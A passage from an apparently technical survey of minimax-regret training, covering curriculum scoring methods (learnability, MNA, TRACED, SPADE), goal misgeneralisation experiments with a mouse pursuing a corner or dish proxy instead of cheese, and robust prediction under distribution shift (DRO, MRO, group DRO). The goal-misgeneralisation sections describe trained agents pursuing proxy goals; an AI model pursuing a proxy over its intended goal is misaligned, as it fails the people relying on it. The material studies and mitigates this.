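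With one robot, all the methods had similar average success over the full 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels for a wide range of $\alpha$. With four robots sharing a map, SFL clearly beat the regret-based methods, which did no better than domain randomisation. In grid mazes, most methods were about equal on the hand-designed tests, and SFL again did best on the worst levels. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomisation on XLand-Minigrid, a set of grid tasks with varying rules and goals.

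Two further tests support the view that the scores were the problem. PLR and ACCEL both improved when learnability replaced MaxMC. A simpler score, which treated all levels that the policy sometimes solves as equally good, also beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though by a smaller margin than $p(1-p)$. Part of SFL's advantage therefore comes from leaving out levels that the policy always or never solves.

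### What is left of the guarantee

PAIRED's guarantee at equilibrium depends on the adversary finding the level with the highest regret. A high learnability score shows that a policy is inconsistent, but a policy can also score low by failing consistently. If no level has a learnability above 0.09, the policy solves each level either at least 90% or at most 10% of the time. A policy that never moves has zero learnability in every level and the largest possible regret in every solvable level.

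The same problem affects PVL and MaxMC. A bound on estimated regret would also bound true regret if the estimate were never too low by more than a known amount. But both scores can be zero in a level that the policy always fails, where true regret is 1. The estimates can therefore be too low by the entire range of regret, so a bound on them rules out no possible value of true regret.

If a test shows that a policy succeeds 90% of the time on its worst 1% of 10,000 randomly drawn levels, its average success is at least 90% on any group that makes up 1% or more of that sample. This is a much stronger result than an overall average of 90%, but the policy could still fail every time on ten of the levels. The sample can also miss rare kinds of level. A kind that occurs once in 100,000 draws has only about a 10% chance of appearing in it.

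### Finding regret in failed runs

Mead and colleagues proposed an estimate that can find high regret even in a run that fails. Suppose the level has no chance events and $V$ is the true value of the current policy. After $t$ steps, the policy has collected some reward and expects $V(s_t)$ from there on. Another policy could repeat the same $t$ actions every time and then carry on like the current one, so the best attainable value is at least the discounted total of the two. Choosing the best moment to make the switch gives a lower bound on regret:

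$$R_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{0\le t\le T}\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\Big] - V(s_0)$$

For example, a policy might have a 30% chance of success at the start of a maze. In one run, it happens to take the correct turn at a fork, which raises its chance to 90%, but then it gets lost. A policy that always took that turn could succeed 90% of the time, so the regret is at least 0.6 if we ignore discounting. With $\lambda=1$ and the same accurate predictions, PVL would be zero for this run.

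The bound fails when a learned network replaces $V$. If the robot sees the goal through a gap that it can't pass, the network may predict 90% success in an impossible level, and the estimate is again 0.6 when true regret is zero. Mead and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting how many future steps the maximum covers, although this underestimates regret more often. They then average over different limits and over the steps of the run, and call the result *maximised negative advantage* (MNA). They also set the score to zero in any level that the policy has never solved.

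That last rule keeps impossible levels out of training, but it also removes solvable levels that the policy always fails. Even the exact bound would not restore the guarantee, because it is a lower bound on regret and the guarantee needs an upper bound. MNA still consistently outperformed the existing estimates as a way to choose training levels, both for replaying random levels and for training a level designer. It also needs far fewer runs per level than measuring the success rate.

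### Adding prediction errors to the score

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a different correction to PVL. It trains a network to predict the policy's next observation and adds $\alpha$ times the network's average error to the score. It also gives a level extra priority if the scores of other levels fell after the policy last trained on it, a measure called co-learnability.

Their justification is that PVL does not measure errors in predicting where actions lead. They prove that such errors change the predicted value by at most $L\,C$ times the prediction network's loss, given two premises. The first is that the predicted values of two states differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the states. The second is that the distance between the predicted and actual next state is at most $C$ times the loss. They give squared error as an example of a suitable loss, but it does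 not generally meet the second premise. With ordinary distance, an error of 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, so $C$ must be at least 10. An error of 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001, so $C$ must be at least 100. The required $C$ keeps growing as the error shrinks, so no single value works for all small errors.

Cho and colleagues then conclude that adding $L\,C$ times the loss gives a tighter worst-case bound on the error in estimated regret. This does not follow, because their result limits the size of the effect of prediction errors but not its direction. If these errors can raise or lower the true figure by up to 0.2, adding 0.2 to the estimate can make it wrong by up to 0.4. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

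On twelve test mazes, TRACED averaged a success rate of 0.66 after 10,000 updates, compared with 0.54 for ACCEL and 0.45 for robust PLR. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL had reached 0.60 and robust PLR 0.65, so TRACED's main gain is in speed. It is less clear which part of the method is responsible. In one comparison, success fell from 0.70 to 0.40 without the prediction error and only to 0.65 without co-learnability. In another, success was 0.60 with the prediction error's weight set to zero and 0.50 with co-learnability's weight set to zero, which suggests that co-learnability mattered more. In JaxNav with four robots, TRACED beat robust PLR and roughly matched SFL over three training runs, without the extra runs SFL uses to measure success rates.

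### What the convergence proof covers

None of these repairs shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues' convergence proof applies to their smoothed regret objective and to a smoothed version of maximin that uses negative return instead of regret. In both cases, the list of levels is fixed and finite, every level keeps some minimum probability, and the policy takes every action with at least some small probability.

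Let $F(x)$ be the objective's value when the network has weights $x$ and the adversary has chosen its best probabilities. The theorem states that training finds weights $x^*$ with

$$\lVert \nabla F(x^*) \rVert < \varepsilon$$

so that no small change to the weights improves the objective quickly. Even a policy that almost never reaches a distant goal can satisfy this condition, because small changes to its weights barely affect its return. The guarantee also applies to the best set of weights encountered during training, which need not be the last. The bound on the number of steps includes a term in $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ can require up to 16 times as many.

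In the maze experiments with exact regret, Monette and colleagues used 4,000 levels and an entropy weight of 0.032. With these settings, smoothing can raise the objective above the true worst regret by up to $0.032 \times \log 4000 \approx 0.27$, which is large given that the maze reward never exceeds 1.

The proof requires the best attainable return in each level, which the researchers could calculate only in the mazes. It does not cover PVL or learnability, because with these scores the policy's gain in return is no longer the adversary's loss. Under learnability, for example, both the policy's return and the adversary's score go up when the policy's success rate rises from 10% to 50%.

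### Tasks for language models

Similar scores now guide systems in which a language model writes the training tasks as computer programs. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* trains an agent this way for Craftax, a survival game. The language model writes variations on existing levels. The system selects these existing levels by learnability from those the agent solves at least half the time. The agent's average return in the full game was 17% higher than with the best earlier method.

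Measuring learnability was harder than in JaxNav because the game also rewards easy actions such as eating. An agent that collected those rewards and ignored the level's goal had a low success rate, which made the level look too hard. The researchers fixed this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, set to at least twice the agent's recent return in the full game.

In *SPADE*, the language model itself is the student. The same model writes tasks, each with a hint, and then attempts them with and without the hint. The estimate of regret for task $e$ with hint $h$ is the difference in average reward:

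$$\widehat{R}(e) = \bar{r}(e \mid h) - \bar{r}(e)$$

In one puzzle, the hint raised the average reward from 0.30 to 0.65, so the estimated regret was 0.35. Estimated regret is zero for impossible tasks and for tasks the model has already mastered, because hints don't improve the reward on either. The hinted model takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist.

The equilibrium proof assumes that a model given a hint always reaches the best performance possible without one. But the two smaller of the three models tested often did worse with hints, so their estimated regret was below zero for long stretches of training. A solvable task has an estimated regret of zero if the hint makes no difference, as does an impossible task.

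The task writer's training reward gives a weight of 0.4 to the regret estimate, with negative estimates set to zero. The other 0.6 depends on the model's success rate without the hint and is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%. The task writer is therefore trained mostly on something close to learnability.

With this reward, the largest model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning rose from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on a fixed collection of hand-built environments raised it to 53.0. When the task writer's reward instead measured how much success on a task differed from the model's recent average, the score was 55.9. This change replaced the whole reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the regret estimate contributed. The tests also measure average performance, so they don't show how the model does on the worst tasks the task writer could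 produce.

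## Rare training levels and learning the wrong goal

A policy can fail in a new level even though it has the skill it needs. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same behaviour in almost all the mazes, so training may produce a mouse that goes to the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere, that mouse still finds its way to the corner easily and stays there.

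This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in several games in 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one of their experiments, in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old place instead of to the coin.

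*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, shows which training objectives allow an agent to learn the wrong goal. The answer depends on how rare the levels are that would expose that goal.

### Proxy goals and distinguishing levels

A *proxy goal* is a reward function that leads to much the same behaviour as the true reward in most training levels, but to very different behaviour in some others. The proxy reward is used only to describe what a policy does, never to train it.

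A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy on that level is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A maze where the mouse cannot reach the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because every policy gets zero reward under the true goal.

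A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret above $C$ under the true goal. Suppose the cheese is ten steps away, off the route to the corner, and the discount factor is 0.999. The best policy earns $0.999^9 \approx 0.99$, while a mouse that goes to the corner and waits earns nothing, so its regret is about 0.99. The definition requires only one such policy because the proxy doesn't determine what the mouse does after reaching the corner, and another proxy-optimal mouse might wander off and find the cheese.

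Abdel Sadek and colleagues then suppose that distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

### Why a good average allows the wrong goal

Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the theorems concern policies that are *ε-optimal*, meaning within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for a given objective. Returns are scaled between 0 and 1, and the policy observes which level it is in.

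If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy is ε-optimal for expected value in training, yet pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best average value there. The proof constructs one:

1. In every non-distinguishing level, the policy does what is best for the proxy. By definition this is also best for the true goal, so its regret is zero.
2. In every distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal policy whose regret is above $C$.
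3. No regret can exceed 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, so the average training regret is at most $\alpha$, which is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\beta$ of deployment, so the average regret there is more than $\beta C$.

With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average during training but loses more than 0.9 in use. This is the same $\varepsilon/\alpha$ bound on rare levels, applied to levels where two goals require different behaviour.

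A policy that pursues the wrong goal has higher average training regret when distinguishing levels are more common. If its regret is above $C$ in all of them, its average training regret is above $\alpha C$, so it can't be ε-optimal once $\alpha C \ge \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $C$ is 0.5, a 2% share of distinguishing levels is enough to rule it out. But this rules out only a policy that fails in every distinguishing level. A policy that goes to the cheese in most of them and to the corner in the rest may still be ε-optimal.

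The theorem shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not that it is likely. The policy that always goes to the cheese is also ε-optimal, and nothing in the proof indicates which of the two policies training is more likely to find.

### Why a small worst-case regret rules it out

The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy that is ε-optimal for minimax regret therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level. For any distribution $\Lambda$ over the level set $\Theta$,

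$$\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\Lambda[V_\theta(\pi')] - \mathbb{E}_\Lambda[V_\theta(\pi)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\Lambda[R_\theta(\pi)] \;\le\; \max_{\theta\in\Theta} R_\theta(\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The equality holds because one policy can achieve the best value in all the levels at once. The policy is therefore ε-optimal under every distribution over $\Theta$, including one with only distinguishing levels. The proof doesn't use the proxy, so designers don't need to guess which wrong goal a policy might learn.

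Conversely, a policy that is ε-optimal under every distribution is also ε-optimal for minimax regret, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the policy's worst level.

The bound limits lost reward, so it still allows the mouse to pursue the proxy where doing so loses little reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that takes 50 extra steps to visit the corner before collecting cheese ten steps away loses only about 0.05. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the bound allows this in every maze where the detour is that short.

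A given $\varepsilon$ is also much harder to reach under minimax regret than under expected value. A policy can come within 0.01 of the best average while failing completely in one level in a thousand. To come within 0.01 of the minimax-regret optimum, it has to do well in every level, which already rules out any serious case of the wrong goal. The theorem shows that minimax regret is the right objective, but not that training can achieve it.

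An imperfect adversary weakens the bound gradually. Suppose that for every policy, the adversary finds levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the policy's true maximum regret, and that training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best result possible against this adversary. A policy with no regret on any level would score zero, so the trained policy's measured regret is at most $\varepsilon$ and its true maximum is at most $\varepsilon + \eta$. However, the adversary must come within $\eta$ of the true maximum for every policy. An adversary that can only build mazes with the cheese in the corner finds no regret in the mouse that goes to the corner, although its true maximum is close to 1. The bound is useless in this case because $\eta$ must also be close to 1.

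The bound is also weaker when the policy can't tell which level it is in. Let $r^*$ be the smallest achievable worst-case regret and $I(\Lambda)$ the irreducible regret of the deployment distribution. The policy's shortfall from the best single policy for $\Lambda$ is then at most

$$\varepsilon + r^* - I(\Lambda)$$

When the level set includes the T-mazes described earlier, an agent can satisfy this bound and still fail completely in ordinary mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using Beukman and colleagues' refinement to address this.

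Under maximin, a single unsolvable maze again makes all policies equally good, including the one that always sends the mouse to the corner. More generally, a maximin policy only needs to earn as much in each level as the best policy can earn in the least rewarding level. This would be quite a strong requirement if every maze were solvable. No shortest path in a grid of this size exceeds 128 steps, so the best return in any maze would be at least $0.999^{127} \approx 0.88$. A maximin policy would therefore have to reach the cheese in at least 88% of runs in every maze.

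### What the guarantee takes for granted

The minimax-regret theorem covers distributions over $\Theta$, so its guarantee holds in deployment only if the levels met there belong to $\Theta$. If a simulator always puts the cheese in the corner, the guarantee applies only to mazes like that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect simulators and learned models of environments to make very broad sets of levels practical. For cases where no level available before deployment distinguishes the two goals, they suggest other approaches, such as a policy that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

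The reward also has to be correct in the rare levels, where designers have probably checked it least. If a bug in the simulator rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner in those levels, a regret-maximising adversary would concentrate training on them and reinforce the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in such cases. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) makes the related suggestion that future work minimise the largest regret over possible correlations between a proxy reward and the true one.

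Even with all this in place, a regret bound measures distance from the best outcome, which doesn't show whether a policy does any harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two other points of comparison. The *baseline value* $V_0$ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The *orthogonal value* $V_\perp$ is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. It is usually far lower, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. They call a value $V$ catastrophic to degree $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, if

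$$V \le \kappa V_\perp + (1-\kappa)V_0$$

In the grid example, $V_0$ is about 7.8 and $V_\perp$ is 0. The reward is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, so no policy can earn more than 10. An agent with an average regret of 3 therefore earns at most 7, which is less than $V_0$, the value if it had never been switched on. An agent with an average regret of 6.1 earns at most 3.9, so it has destroyed at least half of the difference between $V_0$ and $V_\perp$. The mouse can't do this kind of damage, because it earns zero by staying still and no policy earns less.

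### Three tasks with a tempting proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three tasks modelled on earlier ones by Langosco and colleagues. Each takes place in a 13-by-13 grid where every cell has a 25% chance of being a wall. The policy sees the whole grid, and a run lasts up to 128 steps.

| Task | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
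| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys for their own sake |

These labels are approximate, because walls sometimes make the cheese unreachable and random placement sometimes puts it back in the corner. In the dish task, the run ends when the mouse reaches either object, so going to the dish first means missing the cheese. In the third task, opening a chest gives a reward of 1 and uses up a key, while collecting a key gives no reward. Collecting every key is usually right when keys are scarce, but it delays opening the chests when keys are plentiful.

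The researchers varied $\alpha$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$, with 0 and 1 as reference points, and tested every policy only on distinguishing levels. They used domain randomisation for the expected-value objective, and robust PLR and ACCEL for minimax regret. All three methods updated the policy on the same number of steps, 200 million in the cheese tasks and 400 million in Keys and Chests.

They ran both regret-based methods with two measures of regret. The estimated version subtracts the current policy's average return from the highest return ever achieved in the level. The exact version replaces that highest return with the best possible return, which a program computes from the shortest path to the cheese or, in Keys and Chests, by checking 21,600 orders of collecting the objects. They used the exact version to simulate having a better estimator than anyone has for realistic tasks.

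ACCEL's edits could change walls and move the mouse, but they couldn't move the cheese or the dish or change the number of keys or chests. So the adversary could get its first distinguishing level only from the random generator.

### How rare is too rare

Policies trained with domain randomisation learned the true goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, the policies still earned high returns in non-distinguishing levels, but in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. So they were still capable but were pursuing the proxy. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in their coin game, but they didn't try smaller shares above zero.

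Regret-based training generally worked even when distinguishing levels were much rarer. In Cheese in the Corner, every version learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Based on the published training settings, ACCEL would have drawn about 1.6 million random mazes in each cheese task. At that share, only about 16 of them would have been distinguishing, but ACCEL could then fill its buffer with edited copies of those few. Robust PLR can only replay the levels it has drawn, and with estimated regret it was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

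Longer training helped domain randomisation only a little. In the dish task with 0.1% distinguishing levels, its policies gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since more training should reduce $\varepsilon$. When distinguishing levels were rarer, domain randomisation still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

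In another experiment, the distinguishing levels in training had the cheese only within a region near the corner, while the test mazes could have it anywhere. Domain randomisation did badly at every region size tested. The regret-based methods sometimes succeeded, even though many of the test mazes were outside the training set and so not covered by the guarantee.

### Where the adversary fell short

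ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests when it used estimated regret. The estimate depends on a policy having already achieved a high return in the level. That seldom happens by chance when there are only three chests to find, so the estimate is too low in the levels that matter. This was the only task where the adversary, using estimated regret, did not select distinguishing levels more often than the random generator did. ACCEL may have done worse than robust PLR because it also copies the levels that the estimate wrongly favours. The problem disappeared with exact regret, so the estimate was the cause.

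At $\alpha = 0$, ACCEL's ordinary edits couldn't help, because there was no distinguishing level to copy. The researchers then added an edit that moved the cheese to a random place or, in Keys and Chests, randomly chose which of the two objects would be scarce. With this edit, the adversary filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even at $\alpha = 0$, with either measure of regret, and training could avoid the wrong goal. The researchers had to make the cheese's position editable, but they didn't have to tell the program that the corner was a proxy.

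A more restricted version shows how much copying distinguishing levels matters. Its last edit always reset the cheese's position, putting it in the corner with probability $1-\alpha$. This version could create new distinguishing levels, but most copies of an existing one became ordinary mazes. It performed worse than the version whose edits did not move the cheese.

Some policies that did well on average still failed when the cheese was in particular positions. The researchers took one trained policy from each configuration of Cheese in the Corner and ran it in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. More advanced methods and higher values of $\alpha$ generally produced policies that succeeded in more positions, but some methods still failed in a few. A single such failure is enough to give a policy a worst-case regret near 1.

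The maximin experiments failed much as the theory predicts. When the researchers scored the adversary on low return instead of high regret, about 80% of the mazes in its buffer were unsolvable for most values of $\alpha$. By comparison, 18% of random mazes with the cheese in the corner were unsolvable. The unsolvable share of the buffer fell to about half when distinguishing levels were most common. The resulting policies did poorly even with the cheese in the corner, probably because they had seldom received any reward to learn from.

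### Which goal training is likely to find

The first theorem leaves open how likely training is to produce the wrong goal, but the dish task gives some evidence. The policy's input consists of several grids, each marking the location of one kind of object. In the main experiment, six identical grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers used a single grid for the dish, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small values of $\alpha$. Adding grids made domain randomisation much more likely to learn the wrong goal but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 1% threshold therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose to present the maze to the policy.

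*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up. It shares an author with the original and reuses its network design, so it isn't an independent replication. The researchers removed the inner walls and trained on average return with a simpler algorithm. In one run, the cheese was in the corner about a third of the time and otherwise anywhere. The policy first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. At each change, average regret fell sharply and a measure of the policy's complexity rose.

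Their theory of an idealised learner predicts this order. After $n$ runs, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

$$nG + \lambda \log n$$

where $G$ is average regret and $\lambda$ is complexity. A simple policy with more regret wins at first, and a complex policy with less regret overtakes it when $n/\log n$ reaches the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret. If the simple policy goes to the corner and the complex one to the cheese, the difference in regret is proportional to $\alpha$. Suppose the corner policy has a regret of 0.5 in distinguishing levels and the complexities differ by 10. The switch then comes after about 1,500 runs at $\alpha = 0.1$, but after about 250,000 at $\alpha = 0.001$.

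Those figures are only illustrative, because nobody has worked out exactly how the idealised learner relates to the gradient methods that train real networks. But they suggest why a policy might pursue the corner for most of its training and then stop, as happened with the dish at 0.1%.

When no training level distinguishes between two goals, the network's own tendencies determine which one it learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross. "Go to red things" and "go to crosses" fit this training equally well. They then gave each agent mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The choices were also fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted, for 90% of the others,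 which object an agent would reach first more often.

Some agents went through a second stage of training with a different object. They kept some preference for the first object's features, even those the second one lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new one. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation. They used one network design and ran each agent's training only once. They attribute the preference for shape to that type of network, so agents with another design might learn a different proxy.

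## Prediction when the test data differ from the training data

An image classifier can make the same kind of mistake as the mouse that learned to go to the corner. If waterbirds appear over water in nearly all of its training photos, the background predicts the label almost as well as the bird, and the classifier may fail on a duck standing in a field. This is an example of supervised learning, where a system learns from examples to predict a label or a number. Statisticians understand supervised learning better than they understand reinforcement learning, and they can say how much data a worst-case guarantee requires.

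### Worst-case loss and worst-case regret

Here the policy is a predictor $f$, and each level is a distribution $P$ that the test data might follow. Let $L_P(f)$ be the predictor's expected loss under $P$. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) is the maximin objective in this setting, with low loss in place of high return. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed *minimax regret optimisation* (MRO) as an alternative:

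$$\text{DRO:}\;\; \min_f \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} L_P(f), \qquad \text{MRO:}\;\; \min_f \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \Big[L_P(f) - \min_{f'} L_P(f')\Big]$$

The set in this version of DRO contains distributions of data, whereas other versions use a set of reward functions or groups of people with different preferences. Agarwal and Zhang describe each distribution as a reweighting of the training distribution. If a group makes up 1% of the training data and all of the test data, its examples get a weight of 100 and all others get 0. Reweighting can't produce a kind of example that never occurs in training, so neither the worst-case nor the regret-based objective covers test data that contain one.

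Suppose a system has to predict the same number for two groups because it can't tell them apart. Outcomes in group A have a mean of 0 and a variance of 10, while outcomes in group B are always 2. The expected squared error of predicting $c$ is $10+c^2$ in group A and $(2-c)^2$ in group B.

| Prediction | Loss, A | Loss, B | Regret, A | Regret, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
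| 2 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

DRO picks 0, because group A has the higher loss for any prediction above −1.5, and 0 is the best prediction for group A. MRO picks 1. No predictor can remove the 10 points of noise in group A, yet that noise makes DRO ignore group B. DRO would still pick 0 if group B's outcome were anything up to $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Milnor found this weakness in maximin in his comparison, since the noise adds the same loss to every predictor in group A. Without the noise, the best attainable loss would be zero in both groups and both rules would pick 1.

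DRO's choice still makes sense for someone who has to bear the whole loss, including the part due to noise. With DRO, the expected loss in either group is at most 10, whereas with MRO it can reach 11.

Agarwal and Zhang use a similar example to prove that DRO does not ensure low regret. One distribution always produces 0.1, the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6. DRO picks 0.6 because its worst loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But the worst regret of 0.6 is 0.21, compared with 0.03 for 0.3.

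They also give an example in which DRO arguably chooses better. The first predictor has losses of 0 and 1 under two distributions, the second has 0.5 and 0.9, and the third has, say, 0.51 and 0.4. DRO picks the third. MRO picks the second, although its loss is only 0.01 lower than the third's under the first distribution and 0.5 higher under the second. MRO would also pick the third if the first weren't available, so this is another case in which an unchosen option changes the minimax-regret choice.

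### How much data the guarantee needs

In practice, a learner has only $n$ training examples and must estimate every loss from them. Agarwal and Zhang assume that losses lie between 0 and 1 and change at most in proportion to the prediction. They also assume a finite list of possible reweightings, with no weight above $B$. If $\hat f$ minimises the largest regret measured on the sample, then with high probability its true regret under every distribution on the list is at most

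$$r^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}} + \frac{B\,d}{n}\right)$$

Here $r^*$ is the smallest achievable worst-case regret, $C$ is a constant, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest mean squared weight. The term $d$ grows with the logarithm of the number of reweightings and with the complexity of the class of predictors.

For the group that makes up 1% of the training data, the mean squared weight is $0.01\times100^2 = 100$. The square root is then $\sqrt{d/(n/100)}$, as if the learner had only the $n/100$ examples from that group, so a worst-case objective can give a rare group more weight but can't make up for a shortage of examples.

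DRO has a bound with the same error term, but on loss instead of regret. This bound guarantees only that the loss under each distribution will be at most slightly higher than the best achievable worst-case loss, which the noisiest distribution alone may determine.

MRO can also learn faster. With squared error, and a class of predictors that includes the average of any two of its members, the error term becomes

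$$C\left(\sqrt{\frac{r^* B\,d}{n}} + \frac{B\,d}{n}\right)$$

If one predictor is best under every distribution, $r^*$ is zero and the error shrinks roughly as $1/n$, so doubling the data roughly halves it. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case where the same conditions hold but DRO's worst-case loss approaches its optimum no faster than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. Measured regret is less noisy than measured loss because subtracting the benchmark's loss on the same examples cancels much of the noise.

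### When DRO is good enough for linear regression

In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) worked out how much regret DRO's sensitivity to noise can cause. In their problem, a linear model predicts $m$ outputs from $p$ inputs, and an adversary may move the examples by a root-mean-square distance of at most $\varepsilon$. Unlike reweighting, this can create examples that never occurred in training.

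The smallest achievable worst-case regret is proportional to $\kappa\varepsilon^2$, up to a constant factor, where $\kappa$ measures how sensitive the problem is to such changes. With one input and one output,

$$\kappa = 1 + a^2 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

where $a$ is the best slope, $\sigma_E^2$ is the mean squared error that remains at that slope, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the mean square of the input. Problems with steep slopes, or with a lot of noise relative to the inputs, are therefore harder.

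DRO achieves this rate if $\varepsilon$ is small relative to the variation in the inputs, or for any $\varepsilon$ if the noise is concentrated in a few directions among the outputs, as it always is when there is only one output. When the noise is spread over many outputs, DRO's worst-case regret can exceed the best rate by a factor that grows with the dimension. If $\kappa$ is at least 2 and there are at least as many inputs as outputs, this factor is proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. In the constructions used to prove this, the adversary shrinks one input, and the noise in the other outputs leads DRO to give that input much too large a coefficient. The regret of ordinary least squares has no limit, because an input that hardly varies can receive an enormous coefficient.

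MRO achieves the best rate in every case. So does a simpler method that minimises ordinary average loss plus a penalty:

$$\min_A \; L_P(A) + \varepsilon^2 \lVert A\rVert_{\text{op}}^2$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of coefficients, and $\lVert A\rVert_{\text{op}}$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. This method needs no adversary or benchmark, so designers can sometimes get a regret guarantee without optimising regret directly.

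Nietert and Kuhn's main simulations use a hard case they constructed, so they show that the difference can occur but not how common it is. As the number of inputs and outputs rose from 10 to 200 each, DRO's regret grew with the square root of the dimension, while MRO and the penalty method were unaffected. Which method did best also depended on the value of $\varepsilon$ given to each. The penalty method did best when this value was below the true one, and MRO did best for most larger values. When the value was far too large, ordinary least squares beat all three.

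### Networks that fit every training group

The bound on MRO's regret is useful only if the class of predictors is simple relative to the amount of data. Large neural networks can fit almost any training set. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied how this affects DRO. Their version, *group DRO*, covers every mixture of a few known groups. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of its groups' losses, so the worst mixture is always a single group. Group DRO therefore minimises the highest average loss in any group.

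They used three datasets in which a misleading feature usually predicts the label:

- Waterbirds contains 4,795 training photos of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA contains 162,770 photos of celebrities labelled by hair colour, of which 1,387 show blond men.
- MultiNLI contains 206,175 pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In only 1,521 does the second sentence follow even though it contains a negation such as "never".

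With standard settings, both the networks trained on average loss and those trained with group DRO correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. On CelebA, the group DRO network classified every training photo correctly. On new photos, its accuracy was 94.7% overall but only 41.1% in its worst group, the same worst-group accuracy as the network trained on average loss.

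The two objectives barely differ when a network can reach zero loss on every training example, because its loss is then also zero under any reweighting of those examples. Such a network is optimal for both objectives, whether or not it will do well on new examples from a small group.

Group DRO helped much more when the researchers stopped training early, before the networks could fit everything. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group:

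| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

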